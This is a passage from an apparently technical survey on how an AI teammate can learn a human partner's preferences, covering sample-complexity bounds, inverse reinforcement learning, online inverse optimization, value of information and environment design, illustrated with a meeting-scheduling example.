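A weekly meeting gives A about fifty observations a year, so it matters whether A's beliefs converge after ten proposals or ten thousand. The KL divergence gives a first estimate of how many A needs. If θ is +1, each proposal adds on average 0.33 nats (units of natural logarithm) to the log odds of θ = +1 over θ = 0. To reach odds of 99 to 1, which have a logarithm of 4.6, A should need about 4.6/0.33, or 14, proposals.

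That is only an average, and many runs of 14 proposals fall short of it. A reaches 99 to 1 only if B proposes at most one afternoon, which happens in 49% of runs. Two afternoon proposals leave the odds at 51 to 1, and three leave them at 7 to 1. In 8% of runs B proposes four or more, and A then considers θ = 0 more likely than the true value.

### A guarantee for finitely many hypotheses

To be safe, A needs a number of weeks after which such misleading runs are rare. Suppose that the assumptions of the convergence proof hold and that Θ contains K values with equal prior probabilities. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much the action distributions of two hypotheses overlap:

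BC(θ, θ′) = Σ_a √[P(a | θ) P(a | θ′)].

The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if no action is possible under both. Let ρ be the largest coefficient between any two different values in Θ.

Take one rival θ, and let L be its likelihood for the whole history divided by that of the true value θ*. The rival draws level with the truth only if L is at least 1, which means that √L is at least 1. Since √L is never negative, the probability that it reaches 1 cannot exceed its mean (this is Markov's inequality). For a single week, that mean is

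Σ_a P(a | θ*) √[P(a | θ) / P(a | θ*)] = BC(θ, θ*).

Over independent weeks the coefficients multiply, a standard fact that *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) states for a whole family of such measures. After n weeks the mean of √L is therefore at most ρⁿ. There are K − 1 rivals, so the probability that any of them draws level is at most (K − 1)ρⁿ. This is no more than δ if

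n ≥ ln((K − 1)/δ) / ln(1/ρ).

In the scheduling example, the coefficient is 0.648 between the two opposite preferences and 0.908 between indifference and either preference, so ρ is 0.908. With K = 3 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 5.30/0.0968 ≈ 54.8, so after 55 proposals the true value is the most likely one with a probability of at least 99%.

The guarantee of 55 proposals is larger than the estimate of 14 because it must hold in nearly every run, whichever of the three values θ takes, while the estimate describes an average run when θ is +1. In a typical run of 55 proposals, the odds against θ = 0 reach nearly 70 million to 1. A needs that margin because in some runs B happens to propose many afternoons. The guarantee is also higher than necessary because the proof relies on Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean of √L. Summing the exact binomial probabilities shows that 37 proposals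 are enough.

A better proof could not improve the formula by much more than that. The Hellinger divergence between two distributions determines, up to a constant factor, how many observations are needed to tell them apart (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024, *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*). In one common convention, this divergence is 1 minus the Bhattacharyya coefficient.

The number of observations needed grows slowly with the number of hypotheses, because K appears only inside a logarithm. Hindriks and Tykhonov's negotiator had 750 hypotheses for three issues, and if ρ were still 0.908, it would need 116 observations instead of 55. Having hypotheses that are close together increases the number far more. If A considers only θ = 1 and θ = 0.9, ρ is 0.9994 and the formula requires about 8,100 proposals, or 156 years of weekly meetings. Halving the gap between the two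 values of θ roughly quadruples the number of proposals.

A doesn't need to distinguish 1 from 0.9, since it should book the morning in either case. Even in the original problem, A makes good choices long before it is sure of θ. If θ is +1, A books the wrong slot in only three or four weeks on average over an unlimited future, and more than half of those weeks fall in the first month.

### When the learner sets the tasks

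If θ can be any number, A can only estimate it to within some distance ε. How long this takes depends heavily on whether B makes mistakes. Suppose B always chooses optimally, θ lies between −1 and 1, and A can add a lunch of known value to either slot. In the first week A offers no lunch, and B's choice shows whether θ is above or below zero. If B chose the morning, A adds a lunch worth 0.5 to the afternoon the next week, and B's choice shows whether θ is above or below 0.5. Each week halves the remaining interval, so after seven weeks its midpoint is within 0.01 of θ.

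Amin and colleagues prove that the same binary search works for a whole list of rewards at once. In the environment they use, the person can either stay in the current state for good or move for good to a reference state, whose reward the learner fixes at zero. The person stays if the private reward θ(s) plus the task reward R(s) is positive. A complete demonstration shows this choice in every state, so the learner can halve every interval after each task. It needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, however many states there are. (The notation O(·) leaves out constant factors.)

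A can learn this quickly only if B chooses without error. If B's choices are noisy-rational with β = 2, A learns most about θ when the lunch makes B indifferent, because B's proposals are then most sensitive to θ. Even with such lunches, A would need about 10,000 proposals to bring the standard error of its estimate down to 0.01. The number of proposals needed to reach a standard error of ε grows as 1/ε², compared with log(1/ε) for error-free choices.

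### When someone else sets the tasks

A teammate usually can't choose which tasks come up. Amin and colleagues model this by letting "nature" choose every task, possibly in the order that is worst for the learner. In each round, the learner proposes a policy, and the person checks how much worse it is than the optimal policy. If this loss is greater than ε, the round counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the optimal policy. Otherwise, nothing further happens in that round.

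They describe each available policy by a vector x of d features, such as the share of discounted time that it spends in each state. Its value is (θ* + R)·x, where θ* is the person's true private reward, with every entry between −1 and 1. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that is certain to contain θ* and acts as if the centre c were the truth. When it makes a mistake by choosing x where the person would have chosen x*, it knows two things:

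(θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the loss was larger than ε, and

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because x looked at least as good as x* from the centre.

Subtracting the second from the first gives (θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε, so the true θ* lies on a known side of a plane through the centre c. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half.

The number of mistakes is limited because each one shrinks the ellipsoid, which can't become arbitrarily small. By a standard result, cutting an ellipsoid through its centre and enclosing the remaining half reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). Any θ that the cut removes satisfies (θ* − θ)·(x* − x) > ε. The entries of x* − x add up to at most 2 in absolute value, so such a θ must differ from θ* by more than ε/2 in some coordinate. Everything closer to θ* survives, including at least a ball of radius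 ε/4. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d around the cube of possible values. Comparing the two volumes shows that the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). The number of available policies does not appear in the formula, although it can be exponential in the number of states.

With ε = 0.1, the domain assumptions that reduced 80 slot values to 20 weights lower the bound from about 76,000 mistakes to about 4,400. These are worst cases, and a cooperative sequence of tasks would lead to far fewer mistakes, but no learner can avoid a dependence on d entirely. Nature can go through the d coordinates one at a time and test whether that coordinate of θ* lies above or below the midpoint of its remaining interval. If θ* is random, the learner can only guess, so it makes about d/2 mistakes in every pass, and each pass halves the intervals. After about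 log(1/ε) passes, it has made on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

People seldom demonstrate a complete policy, so Amin and colleagues also consider a person who shows only single runs. The person now objects to any single action that loses more than ε compared with the best one, then demonstrates from the state where the learner went wrong. Starting from the beginning would work less well, because the person might never reach that state and might even earn less than the learner did, since both runs involve luck. A single run gives only a noisy picture of the person's policy, so the learner collects a batch of mistakes, averages the demonstrations and makes one cut per batch. The bound on mistakes rises to roughly d²/ε² times a logarithm. Here too, sampling introduces a factor of 1/ε².

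Later work adds up the losses instead of counting the large ones. In online inverse linear optimization, the learner recommends one option from a menu each round and then sees which option an expert chose. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, compare this to a medical resident who watches a senior physician choose treatments for many patients but never hears the reasons. The learner's regret is the total value its recommendations lose, judged by the expert's standards. Early methods had regret that grew with the number of rounds. Sakaue's *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (September 2026) proved that expected regret can stay below a constant times √d for any number of rounds, but the constant was about two million and the proof gave no practical limit on computing time. A month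 later, Gupta and colleagues lowered the bound to 13√d with a method that uses no randomness and runs in polynomial time.

Both results assume that θ and the options are vectors of length at most 1. In the worst case, no method can keep the average total loss below √d. Each of the first d rounds can present two opposite options that differ in an attribute that has not come up before, so the learner can only guess. A wrong guess loses 2/√d, and half the guesses are wrong on average, so the average loss over d rounds is √d. For 20 weights, the method's total loss is guaranteed to be at most 58, and no method can guarantee less than 4.5.

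If every weight may lie between −1 and 1, as in Amin and colleagues' model, θ can be up to √d times longer and the regret bound becomes 13d. With 20 weights, the total loss is at most 260, so there can be at most 2,600 mistakes of size 0.1. This is lower than the ellipsoid method's bound of 4,400, although the ellipsoid bound is lower when ε is very small.

Gupta and colleagues note that these guarantees hold even if the expert is imperfect, as long as the expert's choice in each round is at least as good as the learner's recommendation. A noisy-rational B would sometimes violate this condition by picking a worse slot than the one A suggested.

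### Few mistakes do not mean that θ is known

A learner can stop making mistakes while still knowing very little about θ. If the task never changes, the learner can avoid mistakes by copying a single demonstration. If B and A only choose between Monday morning and Monday afternoon, A will soon choose well without learning anything about Thursdays. A may then make a new mistake when they first schedule a Thursday meeting, but the bound already includes such mistakes.

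Amin and colleagues show that if the learner could make no further mistake in any possible task, its estimate of θ would be within ε of the truth in every coordinate. A run of successes in the tasks that happen to arise is much weaker evidence, and a learner that can't choose tasks has no way to test itself on the rest. A learner that can choose the task rewards but not the environment can identify θ if the available policies differ in every direction of the feature space, but its estimate is proportionally less accurate if they hardly differ in some direction. If every policy gives the same amount of some feature, nothing the person does can reveal that feature's weight.

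The regret bounds have the same limitation. Gupta and colleagues' method never rules out any value of the hidden vector. Sakaue also points out that a method with bounded regret can still make infinitely many suboptimal recommendations, because infinitely many tiny losses can add up to a finite total. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) presents a method that makes only finitely many mistakes when the options are vectors of whole numbers, as they would be if A described each slot by yes-or-no features.

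### Cooperating with a population

So far A has learned about B only from B. It could also watch B's colleagues work with one another and learn how people in this office usually find out what a new partner wants. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, asked how many recorded interactions of this kind a newcomer needs. The revised version, by Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), has a new lower bound and an upper bound that no longer grows with the number of possible payoff functions.

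Two agents play the same game T times. Each has N actions and knows only its own payoffs. In one example, an experienced surgeon operates with an inexperienced one. If both work fast, their payoffs are 4 and 2, and if both work cautiously, each gets 7. The experienced surgeon will work too fast if they wrongly believe that their partner is equally experienced.

The first assumption about the population is consistency. Whatever the partner does, a member's average payoff over the T rounds is, with high probability, at most ε below what its best single action would have earned in hindsight. The second is compatibility. When two members play each other, both do about as well, with high probability, as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other. The newcomer tries to keep its "altruistic regret" low. This regret is how far the partner's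 payoff falls below its payoff in whichever of these equilibria is worst for the partner. The measure ignores the newcomer's own payoff, which also matters to a team that adds up private utilities.

A partner can behave consistently without revealing what it wants. If the newcomer's action alone decides the partner's payoff, as with the agenda, anything the partner does is consistent. In Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' example, the newcomer can only guess between two possible games and is wrong half the time, however many records it has.

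With compatibility alone, members may recognise each other by a password. Each plays a random sequence of actions for k − 1 rounds, and in round k each must give the correct reply to the other's sequence. After a wrong reply, the partner plays a worthless action until the end. A newcomer can learn the replies only from recorded interactions, and it has to guess when it meets a sequence that is not in the records. From K records, its expected altruistic regret is at least

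(T − k)/e × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × min{1/2, ((N − 1)^(k−1) − 1)/(2K + 1)}.

With 11 actions, a five-round password has 10,000 possible sequences. The last factor falls to 1% only after about half a million records.

Both assumptions together are not enough for a newcomer to cooperate without any records. Consistency allows an average loss of ε per round, so members can use about εT rounds to test whether the newcomer knows a password and still count as consistent. If the newcomer fails, the members switch to behaviour that is consistent but reveals nothing about their payoffs.

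Together, though, the assumptions make the records much more useful. The newcomer imitates a member of the population only for the first m rounds. If the imitation is good, compatibility implies that both players do well in this phase. The newcomer then picks one of the partner's past actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner used it, and looks up how often it had itself played each of its own actions in the rounds when the partner used that action. It plays its actions with those frequencies for the rest of the game. The newcomer doesn't need to work out the partner's payoffs, because a consistent partner will find a good response to these frequencies itself. On average, this response gives the partner about the same payoff as in the first phase.

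The error due to imperfect imitation is at most N^(2(m+1)) × m × log(K)/K. This bound grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, but not with the length of the whole game. With two actions (N = 2) and five rounds of imitation (m = 5), about three million recorded interactions (K) bring the bound down to 0.1. Imitating all of a 50-round game would require about 10³⁵. This reduction requires compatibility to hold within the first m rounds, so it is available only if members of the population coordinate quickly. Three million recorded interactions is still far more than most teams will ever have, and using the method with fewer would require further assumptions about how people behave.

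### Estimating the whole feasible set

A more cautious learner may want the feasible set instead of a single estimate, especially if it must later act in a new situation. With several agents, this set can be very large. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two hunters who can each hunt a stag or a hare. If both always hunt the stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone. The data do not restrict the payoff to a hunter who keeps hunting the stag while the other switches, or the payoffs when both hunt hares, so hunting hares together could be very bad or nearly as good as hunting the stag together.

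Freihaut and Ramponi give what they describe as the first sample complexity results for this problem. Their learner can query a simulator of the environment from any state. They judge an inferred reward by the most that any player could gain, in the true game, by deviating from the policies that the reward recommends. To keep this gain below ε, their method needs a number of samples of order

γ² R² S |A₁| × … × |Aₙ| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

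up to logarithms, where S is the number of states, R the largest possible reward and |Aᵢ| the number of actions of player i. The product makes the bound exponential in the number of players. With ten actions each, it contributes a factor of 100 for two players and 100,000 for five. At least part of this cost comes from the environment, which may respond differently to every combination of actions. A team that already knows how its environment works, as A does, can avoid that part.

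They also analyse noisy-rational players, whose occasional deviations reveal more than a fixed equilibrium does. For these players, the bound has an extra factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability with which a player takes any action. For B, that probability is 0.12, so the factor is about 5,000. If β were 4 instead of 2, the factor would be nearly ten million, because the observer would rarely see B's less preferred choice.

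Freihaut and Ramponi argue that noise also leaves the game with a single equilibrium, so the observer need not work out which one the players have chosen. This holds only if there is enough noise. Suppose hunters get 3 each if they hunt the stag together, 1 each if they hunt hares together, and nothing if they choose differently. With β = 5, the game still has at least two equilibria. In one, hunters expect hares and choose hares about 99% of the time. In the other, they expect the stag and almost always choose the stag.

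Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, found essentially matching upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds needed in a one-step game with two players. Their observer sees independent rounds of play from a fixed equilibrium and has to recover all the payoff tables that fit it, with every entry accurate to within ε. If the equilibrium is exact, no number of rounds is enough in general, because the observer can hardly tell an action that is never taken from one that is taken once in a million rounds, and the two allow very different sets of payoff tables. The first only has to be no better than the actions the player usually takes, while the second has to be exactly as good as them.

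The problem becomes solvable if the players take each action either never or with a probability of at least π. With n actions per player and a failure probability of δ, the observer then needs on the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

rounds. The first term is the time it takes to see every action that the players use. If B uses some option in 1% of weeks, A must wait about 460 weeks to be 99% sure of having seen it. The second term is the usual cost of estimating frequencies. A very simple method achieves this rate up to logarithms: count how often each player takes each action, and return all the games in which those frequencies form an equilibrium.

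If the players may fall short of their best responses by up to α, the required number of interactions becomes (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α), and no minimum probability is necessary. The tolerance α offsets the effect of rare actions, but a smaller α requires more interactions.

For competitive games with many steps, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) bounds the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set of rewards when players act noisily and features describe the rewards. The bound gets worse when some features nearly duplicate others.

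Watching several people who want the same thing can shrink the feasible set faster than watching one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer knows how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best policy. The observer can then rule out any reward under which a demonstrator would fall short by more than that. Suppose that B and C share the same θ, between −1 and 1. B proposes mornings in 70% of weeks and loses at most 0.2 a week on average through bad choices. If θ is positive, B's average loss is 0.3θ, which can't exceed 0.2, so θ is at most 0.67. If θ is negative, the loss is 0.7 times its size, so θ is at least −0.29. C proposes mornings in 90% of weeks and loses at most 0.1, which raises the lower limit to −0.11. Together, B's and C's choices confine θ to the range from −0.11 to 0.67, even though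 neither colleague is reliable.

Kim and colleagues prove that such a set can come arbitrarily close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. This requires that the demonstrators behave differently enough and that the stated limits on their losses are nearly exact. For instance, if θ is 0.67, B loses exactly 0.2 a week, which equals the stated upper limit. If someone underestimates B's losses, the method may exclude the true θ.

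Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that no method can efficiently estimate even a single agent's feasible set when there are very many states. This holds even if a few known features determine all the rewards and transitions. They instead propose scoring candidate rewards one at a time by how much reward the observed agent would be losing if that candidate were the true one. The number of environment samples this takes grows roughly as d²/ε², where d is the number of features, and does not depend on the number of states.

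By this score, a B who proposes mornings in 88% of weeks would lose 0.12 a week if θ were +1, 0.88 if θ were −1, and nothing if θ were 0, so indifference fits best. The score can rule out rewards that are inconsistent with B's behaviour, but to prefer +1 to 0, A still needs a behaviour model in which an indifferent B would propose mornings less often.

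## Choosing actions that reveal preferences

A learner that sets its own tasks can learn much faster than one that waits for evidence, as Amin and colleagues' binary search showed. But A and B also have meetings to hold, so the action that reveals the most about B may not be the best one for the team this week.

Suppose A has narrowed θ down to +1 or +3 and considers the two equally likely. With β = 2, B proposes mornings in 88% of weeks if θ is +1 and in 99.8% if θ is +3. These rates are so similar that, if θ is +3, each proposal adds only 0.115 nats on average to the log odds of +3 over +1, and A needs about 40 proposals to reach odds of 99 to 1. Now suppose A offers B a favour worth 2, such as taking the minutes, whenever they meet in the afternoon. The log odds of a morning proposal become β(θ − 2), so B proposes mornings in 12% of weeks if θ is +1 and in 88% if θ is +3. Each proposal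 then adds 1.52 nats on average, and A needs only about 3. If the favour were worth 10, B would propose afternoons almost every week in both cases, and A would again learn almost nothing.

### What the information is worth

As long as A values an afternoon only 0.6 more than a morning, the team should meet in the morning whether θ is +1 or +3. Learning which is true would not change that decision, so even a small favour would be wasted.

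Suppose instead that A's circumstances change, and A now values an afternoon 1.8 more. A morning then gains the team 1.2 if θ is +3 and loses it 0.8 if θ is +1. Without further evidence A books the morning and expects to gain 0.2. If A knew θ, it would book the morning only when θ is +3, for an expected gain of 0.6. The difference of 0.4 a week is the value of perfect information:

VPI = E[max_a U(a, θ)] − max_a E[U(a, θ)],

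where U(a, θ) is the team's utility from action a. It is never negative, because A can always ignore what it learns. It is zero when a single action is best for every θ that A considers possible.

A single answer to A's offer gives A imperfect information about θ. If B still proposes a morning, the mean of θ rises to 2.76 and A books the morning. If B proposes an afternoon, the mean falls to 1.24 and A books the afternoon. Making the offer raises the expected gain from the slot by 0.23, from 0.25 when A just listens to B's proposal to 0.48.

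A has to weigh this against the effort of doing the favour. Suppose the favour takes effort worth 2.5, so that the team loses 0.5 each time A does it. B accepts half the time, so the expected loss is 0.25. A should not make the offer if this is the last meeting, but it should if at least one more will follow, because it can then use B's answer twice.

Further offers are harder to value. A second one adds only 0.02 to the expected gain in each later week, while a third adds 0.06, because the first two answers cancel out when they conflict and only a third can break the tie. An agent that judges each offer by its immediate effect would undervalue the second. To get the balance exactly right, A has to plan over whole sequences of offers and answers, which soon becomes impractical in larger problems.

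### Setting the environment for a partner

Even when A has no favours to offer, it can probe B's preferences through its own part of the joint work. In the setting of Kleine Büning and colleagues, A commits to a policy before B responds. That policy determines where each of B's actions leads, so it is part of B's environment. If A unlocks doors in a maze, for example, it is in effect choosing the maze's layout. Each new policy puts B in a different MDP with the same reward function.

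A can learn a great deal about B's reward function from B's response to a single well-chosen policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that A has a policy with an optimal response that only the true reward function and its positive affine transformations can explain. The proof assumes that B responds optimally and that A's policies can give B's actions any consequences. If the team shares one reward, A doesn't need to know the reward function more precisely than this.

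For example, suppose three states are worth 0, 0.4 and 1 to B. A has B choose between the middle state and a lottery that gives the best state with probability 0.4 and the worst otherwise. B is indifferent. If B takes the lottery in one place and the middle state in another, the middle state must be worth exactly 0.4 on this scale.

A could set the lottery to 0.4 only if it already knew the answer. This limitation is general. If B strictly preferred each of its choices to the alternatives, slightly different rewards would explain those choices equally well, so a fully revealing policy has to make B exactly indifferent somewhere. B must also happen to break the ties in the revealing way. The theorem is therefore more useful for checking a guess than for finding one, and Kleine Büning and colleagues point out that A can check any candidate reward function in a single episode. They also call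 the premise about A's power very strong. In the maze, for example, an agent that can only unlock doors cannot make B jump from one side to the other.

Their learning algorithm does not need that power. It assumes that B responds optimally and that A sees B's complete policy after each episode. It repeats four steps:

1. A commits to a policy and observes B's response.
2. A adds the linear inequalities that make this response optimal to those from earlier episodes.
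3. A picks a random direction and uses linear programming to find the reward function that lies furthest in that direction among those that satisfy all the inequalities. To fix the scale, it considers only non-negative rewards that add up to one. If the result is the same reward in every state, which would explain any behaviour, A draws a new direction.
4. A computes the best joint policy for this reward function and commits to its own half of it in the next episode.

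A draws a reward function and plays the policy that would be best for the team if that function were true. It never picks a policy merely to learn from it, and explores only because it keeps drawing different reward functions.

The average loss per episode converges to zero with probability one under two further conditions. First, B must choose at random among equally good responses. Second, whenever acting on a wrong reward function would cause the team a loss, B must have an optimal response that is inconsistent with that function. The agenda example fails the second condition because B's proposals never show whether an agenda is worth writing. Kleine Büning and colleagues do not prove a bound on how fast the loss falls, but they expect any such bound to depend on how strongly A's policy affects the consequences of B's actions.

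If B's choices are noisy-rational, B will sometimes violate the inequalities, so the Bayesian version of the method replaces them with a posterior. In this version, A sees only the path that the two agents took and does not know β. A starts with a uniform prior over reward functions and an exponential prior over β, and samples both by Markov chain Monte Carlo. For each episode, A computes the likelihood from the Q* values in the environment that A's own policy created.

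Planning is also harder when B sometimes makes mistakes. How reliably B acts in one state depends on how much its choice affects later rewards, which depends on A's policy in other states. A may therefore have no single policy that is best from every starting state, and standard dynamic programming requires one. An approximate method that allowed for B's mistakes reliably improved the team's performance.

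Kleine Büning and colleagues tested both versions with simulated partners. In one environment, the two agents steer a cart through a grid of 49 cells to collect three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. Only B knows where the rewards are. The doors between cells are locked, and at each step A unlocks two of the doors around the cart and B tries to move it. The other environment used randomly generated MDPs with 200 states. For comparison, a standard IRL learner was given only B's response to A's first policy, which was random.

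With optimal responses, the interactive learner was losing much less per episode than the standard learner after only a few episodes. In the noisy version (β = 10), the standard learner improved its estimate by collecting more paths from its one environment, but the same number of paths from new environments improved the estimate much more. If anything, the comparison disadvantaged the interactive learner, because its score included the losses it incurred while learning.

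A follow-up, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), adds a rule for choosing the next environment. For each available environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under its current posterior. It then picks the environment where this loss is greatest. This loss equals the value of perfect information, so the rule selects the environment in which knowing the reward function would help most. Suppose A had to choose slots purely on B's behalf, with θ equally likely to be +1 or +3. The value of perfect information would be zero without a favour and would peak at 0.5 with a favour worth 2, the same favour that made B's proposals so revealing.

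This rule also avoids using demonstrations on states that no good policy would visit. If the greatest loss is zero, the policy that is best for the posterior mean reward is optimal in every available environment. In one example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. In a single maze, the expert would visit the same goal every time, and the learner would never find the other two. Three mazes chosen by the rule revealed all the goals and most of the lava.

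### Paying agents that remember

Both of these methods assume that B plans afresh for each new environment. An agent that learns by trial and error also responds to what happened in earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues report strong impossibility results for learning such an agent's preferences through one's own actions alone, but show that payments make it possible. Their results assume an outside principal who does not play the game, sees what the agents do and can afford to pay them, and few teams have such a principal.

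The agents may use any learning algorithm with low regret, meaning that over T rounds an agent earns at most C√T less than the best single action would have earned it under the payments the principal actually offered. Binary search for θ, which varies the payment for afternoons until B switches, fails because an agent that has done well so far can choose worse actions later and still stay within the regret bound.

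Suppose B chooses the slot itself and θ is 1. For the first 100 weeks the principal pays B 2 for each afternoon, and B chooses afternoons. For the next 100 weeks the principal pays nothing, and B chooses mornings. B has then earned 300, while choosing the same slot every week would have earned it 200, whichever slot it chose. B could now choose unpaid afternoons for another 100 weeks and still have earned as much as if it had chosen mornings in all 300 weeks. A principal who assumed that those last 100 choices reflected B's preference would wrongly conclude that B prefers afternoons.

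Zhang and colleagues' solution is to treat the problem as a zero-sum game. The agent tries to maximise its utility plus its payments, and the principal sets the payments as if its only aim were to keep that total low. Each action's payment must lie between 0 and 2, and the payments for all m actions must add up to m. If some action were worth more than the rest, the agent would move to it and the principal would cut its payment. The only equilibrium payments are therefore those that exactly cancel the agent's preferences:

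p = 1 − u,

where u lists the agent's utilities, measured from their average. To reach this point, the principal lowers the payment for whatever the agent has just done by a small step and raises the others to keep the total at m. It does not need to know u to do this. If θ is 1, the average payments settle near 0.5 for a morning and 1.5 for an afternoon, and the difference between them is θ.

B's memory is no longer a problem, because the proof uses only totals over the whole period. When two low-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium whichever algorithms they use. With one agent, the principal needs on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds to learn the agent's utilities to within ε.

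With several agents, the principal also has to learn how much each agent values its actions for every combination of the others' actions. To study one agent, the principal sends each of the others a signal saying which action to take and pays 2 for compliance. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so this payment always outweighs an agent's own preferences. The agent being studied gets a special signal and goes through the single-agent procedure. The signals also keep an agent's history from distorting what the principal learns, provided that the agent has low regret for every signal separately. Otherwise, an agent could build up a good record while the principal was studying the others and then behave arbitrarily when its own turn came.

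The principal can then learn the game, though only up to strategic equivalence, in a number of rounds that is at most a polynomial in M divided by ε². M is the number of combinations of actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. No method can improve on the 1/ε² dependence, because an agent allowed a regret of C√T can act throughout as if its utilities were slightly different. The total payments grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

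Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, later made binary search work. They assume that an agent learns separately in each context, a label the principal attaches to a round, and they use a new context for every payment level. The principal tests two levels at a time, one on each side of the midpoint of the remaining interval. If an agent is almost indifferent at one level, its choices there may be inconclusive, but the other level is then far enough away to give a clear answer. Each pair of tests shrinks the interval by at least a sixth. For a single agent, the number of rounds is proportional to m/ε², so it grows much more slowly with the number of actions. The constants are still large for a weekly meeting, since even with C = 1 the first pair of tests takes 512 rounds, or almost ten years.

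Yorulmaz and Başar also cover games in which players move several times and may hold private information, as in poker. The principal sees only how each game went, but the players' incentives also depend on what they would have done in situations that did not arise. The method pays players for following a prescribed plan. It raises the payment of the player under study whenever another player departs from the plan, so that such departures cannot make an alternative look worse than it is. The bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the probability of reaching the rarest relevant situation. If that situation arises in 1% of games, the factor is 10,000. The method must also go through every combination of complete plans, so it suits only very small games.

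### Trying out new partners

An agent may also be able to choose whom it works with. *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) studies agents that repeatedly form teams, carry out a project and learn about their partners from the result. The unknown types are abilities, but an agent could value information about a partner's preferences in the same way.

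In an example based on theirs, a carpenter needs an electrician for a project that pays 1,000 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 0.8 with a good electrician, 0.4 with a medium one and 0.1 with a bad one. The carpenter believes the first electrician is good, medium or bad with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The expected rewards are 540 and 430, so trying the second electrician lowers the expected reward by 110. The carpenter benefits from the trial only if the second electrician turns out to be good, which would raise the expected reward of a later project from 540 to 800. Since the probability of this is 0.3, the expected gain is 78, which is less than the 110 lost, so the trial is not worthwhile.

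The carpenter also learns from working with the first electrician, and can switch to the second if the first turns out to be medium or bad. That option is worth 75. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier add the value of information to the expected reward, which gives 615 for the first electrician and 508 for the second. If the carpenter hires the first and the project fails, the probability that the first is good drops from 0.5 to 0.22 and the expected reward from hiring the first falls to 370, so the second electrician now looks better.

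This calculation is approximate, with two main errors. It assumes that one project completely reveals a partner's type, which overstates the value of a trial. It also counts the benefit for only one later project, which understates the value if the carpenter has dozens ahead. An exact solution would treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state and plan over all the ways they might change, but this is feasible only for the smallest problems.

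Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compared the rule with simpler and more elaborate ones in 500-round simulations of software companies. The table covers ten agents that negotiated at length before each project. It gives their reward per round in the last 50 rounds, as a share of what agents who knew all the types earned. The agents began with either uniform priors or misleading ones that put a probability of 0.7 on a wrong type.

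| How agents value a team | Uniform prior | Misleading prior |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward plus value of information | 77% | 74% |
| Reward if each partner has its most probable type | 70% | 55% |
| Expected reward of the next project only | 62% | 58% |
| Expected reward, looking one round ahead | 40% | 43% |

Agents that looked ahead did badly because they had to predict which teams would form next and could do so only crudely. Agents using the value-of-information rule did not always earn the most. With five agents, uniform priors and long negotiations, they earned 50% of the informed reward in the last 50 rounds, while agents that treated the most probable type as certain earned 92%. The latter's overconfidence made them try new partners after small changes in belief, and in that simple setting they soon found good ones.

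The successful agents often knew little about one another. In the ten-agent test with misleading priors, the agents that used the value of information ended up giving the partner's true type a probability above one half in only 8 of the 90 pairings of an agent with a potential partner. An earlier paper, *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2008), argues that agents should not reduce uncertainty for its own sake and predicts that they will never learn much about unpromising partners.

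An agent can use what it learns about a partner in other tasks. In another of the 2010 simulations, five bandits committed petty crimes in pairs for 400 rounds before they could rob a train, a job that required three particular members. The bandits that had taken the value of information into account earned the most from the train.

### The burden on the teammate

Probing uses up B's time and patience as well as A's. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore limit the learner to a fixed number of demonstrations. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take a more flexible approach for agents built on large language models, which often have to decide whether to act on a vague request or ask the user what it means. The agent asks only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the user's mental effort in answering. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight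 booking, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility where questions were burdensome.

By the same rule, A should often ask B outright. With A's stronger preference for afternoons, an accurate answer would raise the team's expected gain this week from 0.25 to 0.60. If answering reduces B's gain by less than 0.35, the question is worth asking even for a single meeting, whereas the favour was not. To make this comparison, A needs some idea of how much B minds being interrupted, which is itself one of B's unknown preferences.

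The drawbacks of steering agents are harder to quantify. Zhang and colleagues developed their method partly for steering. Once the principal has learned the agents' utilities, it chooses the recommendations and payments that best serve its own objective, paying just enough for the agents to follow the recommendations. Yorulmaz and Başar's mediator does the same, and its average payment gradually falls towards zero, although halving the guaranteed bound takes about 256 times as many rounds. Neither method requires the objective to include the agents' welfare.

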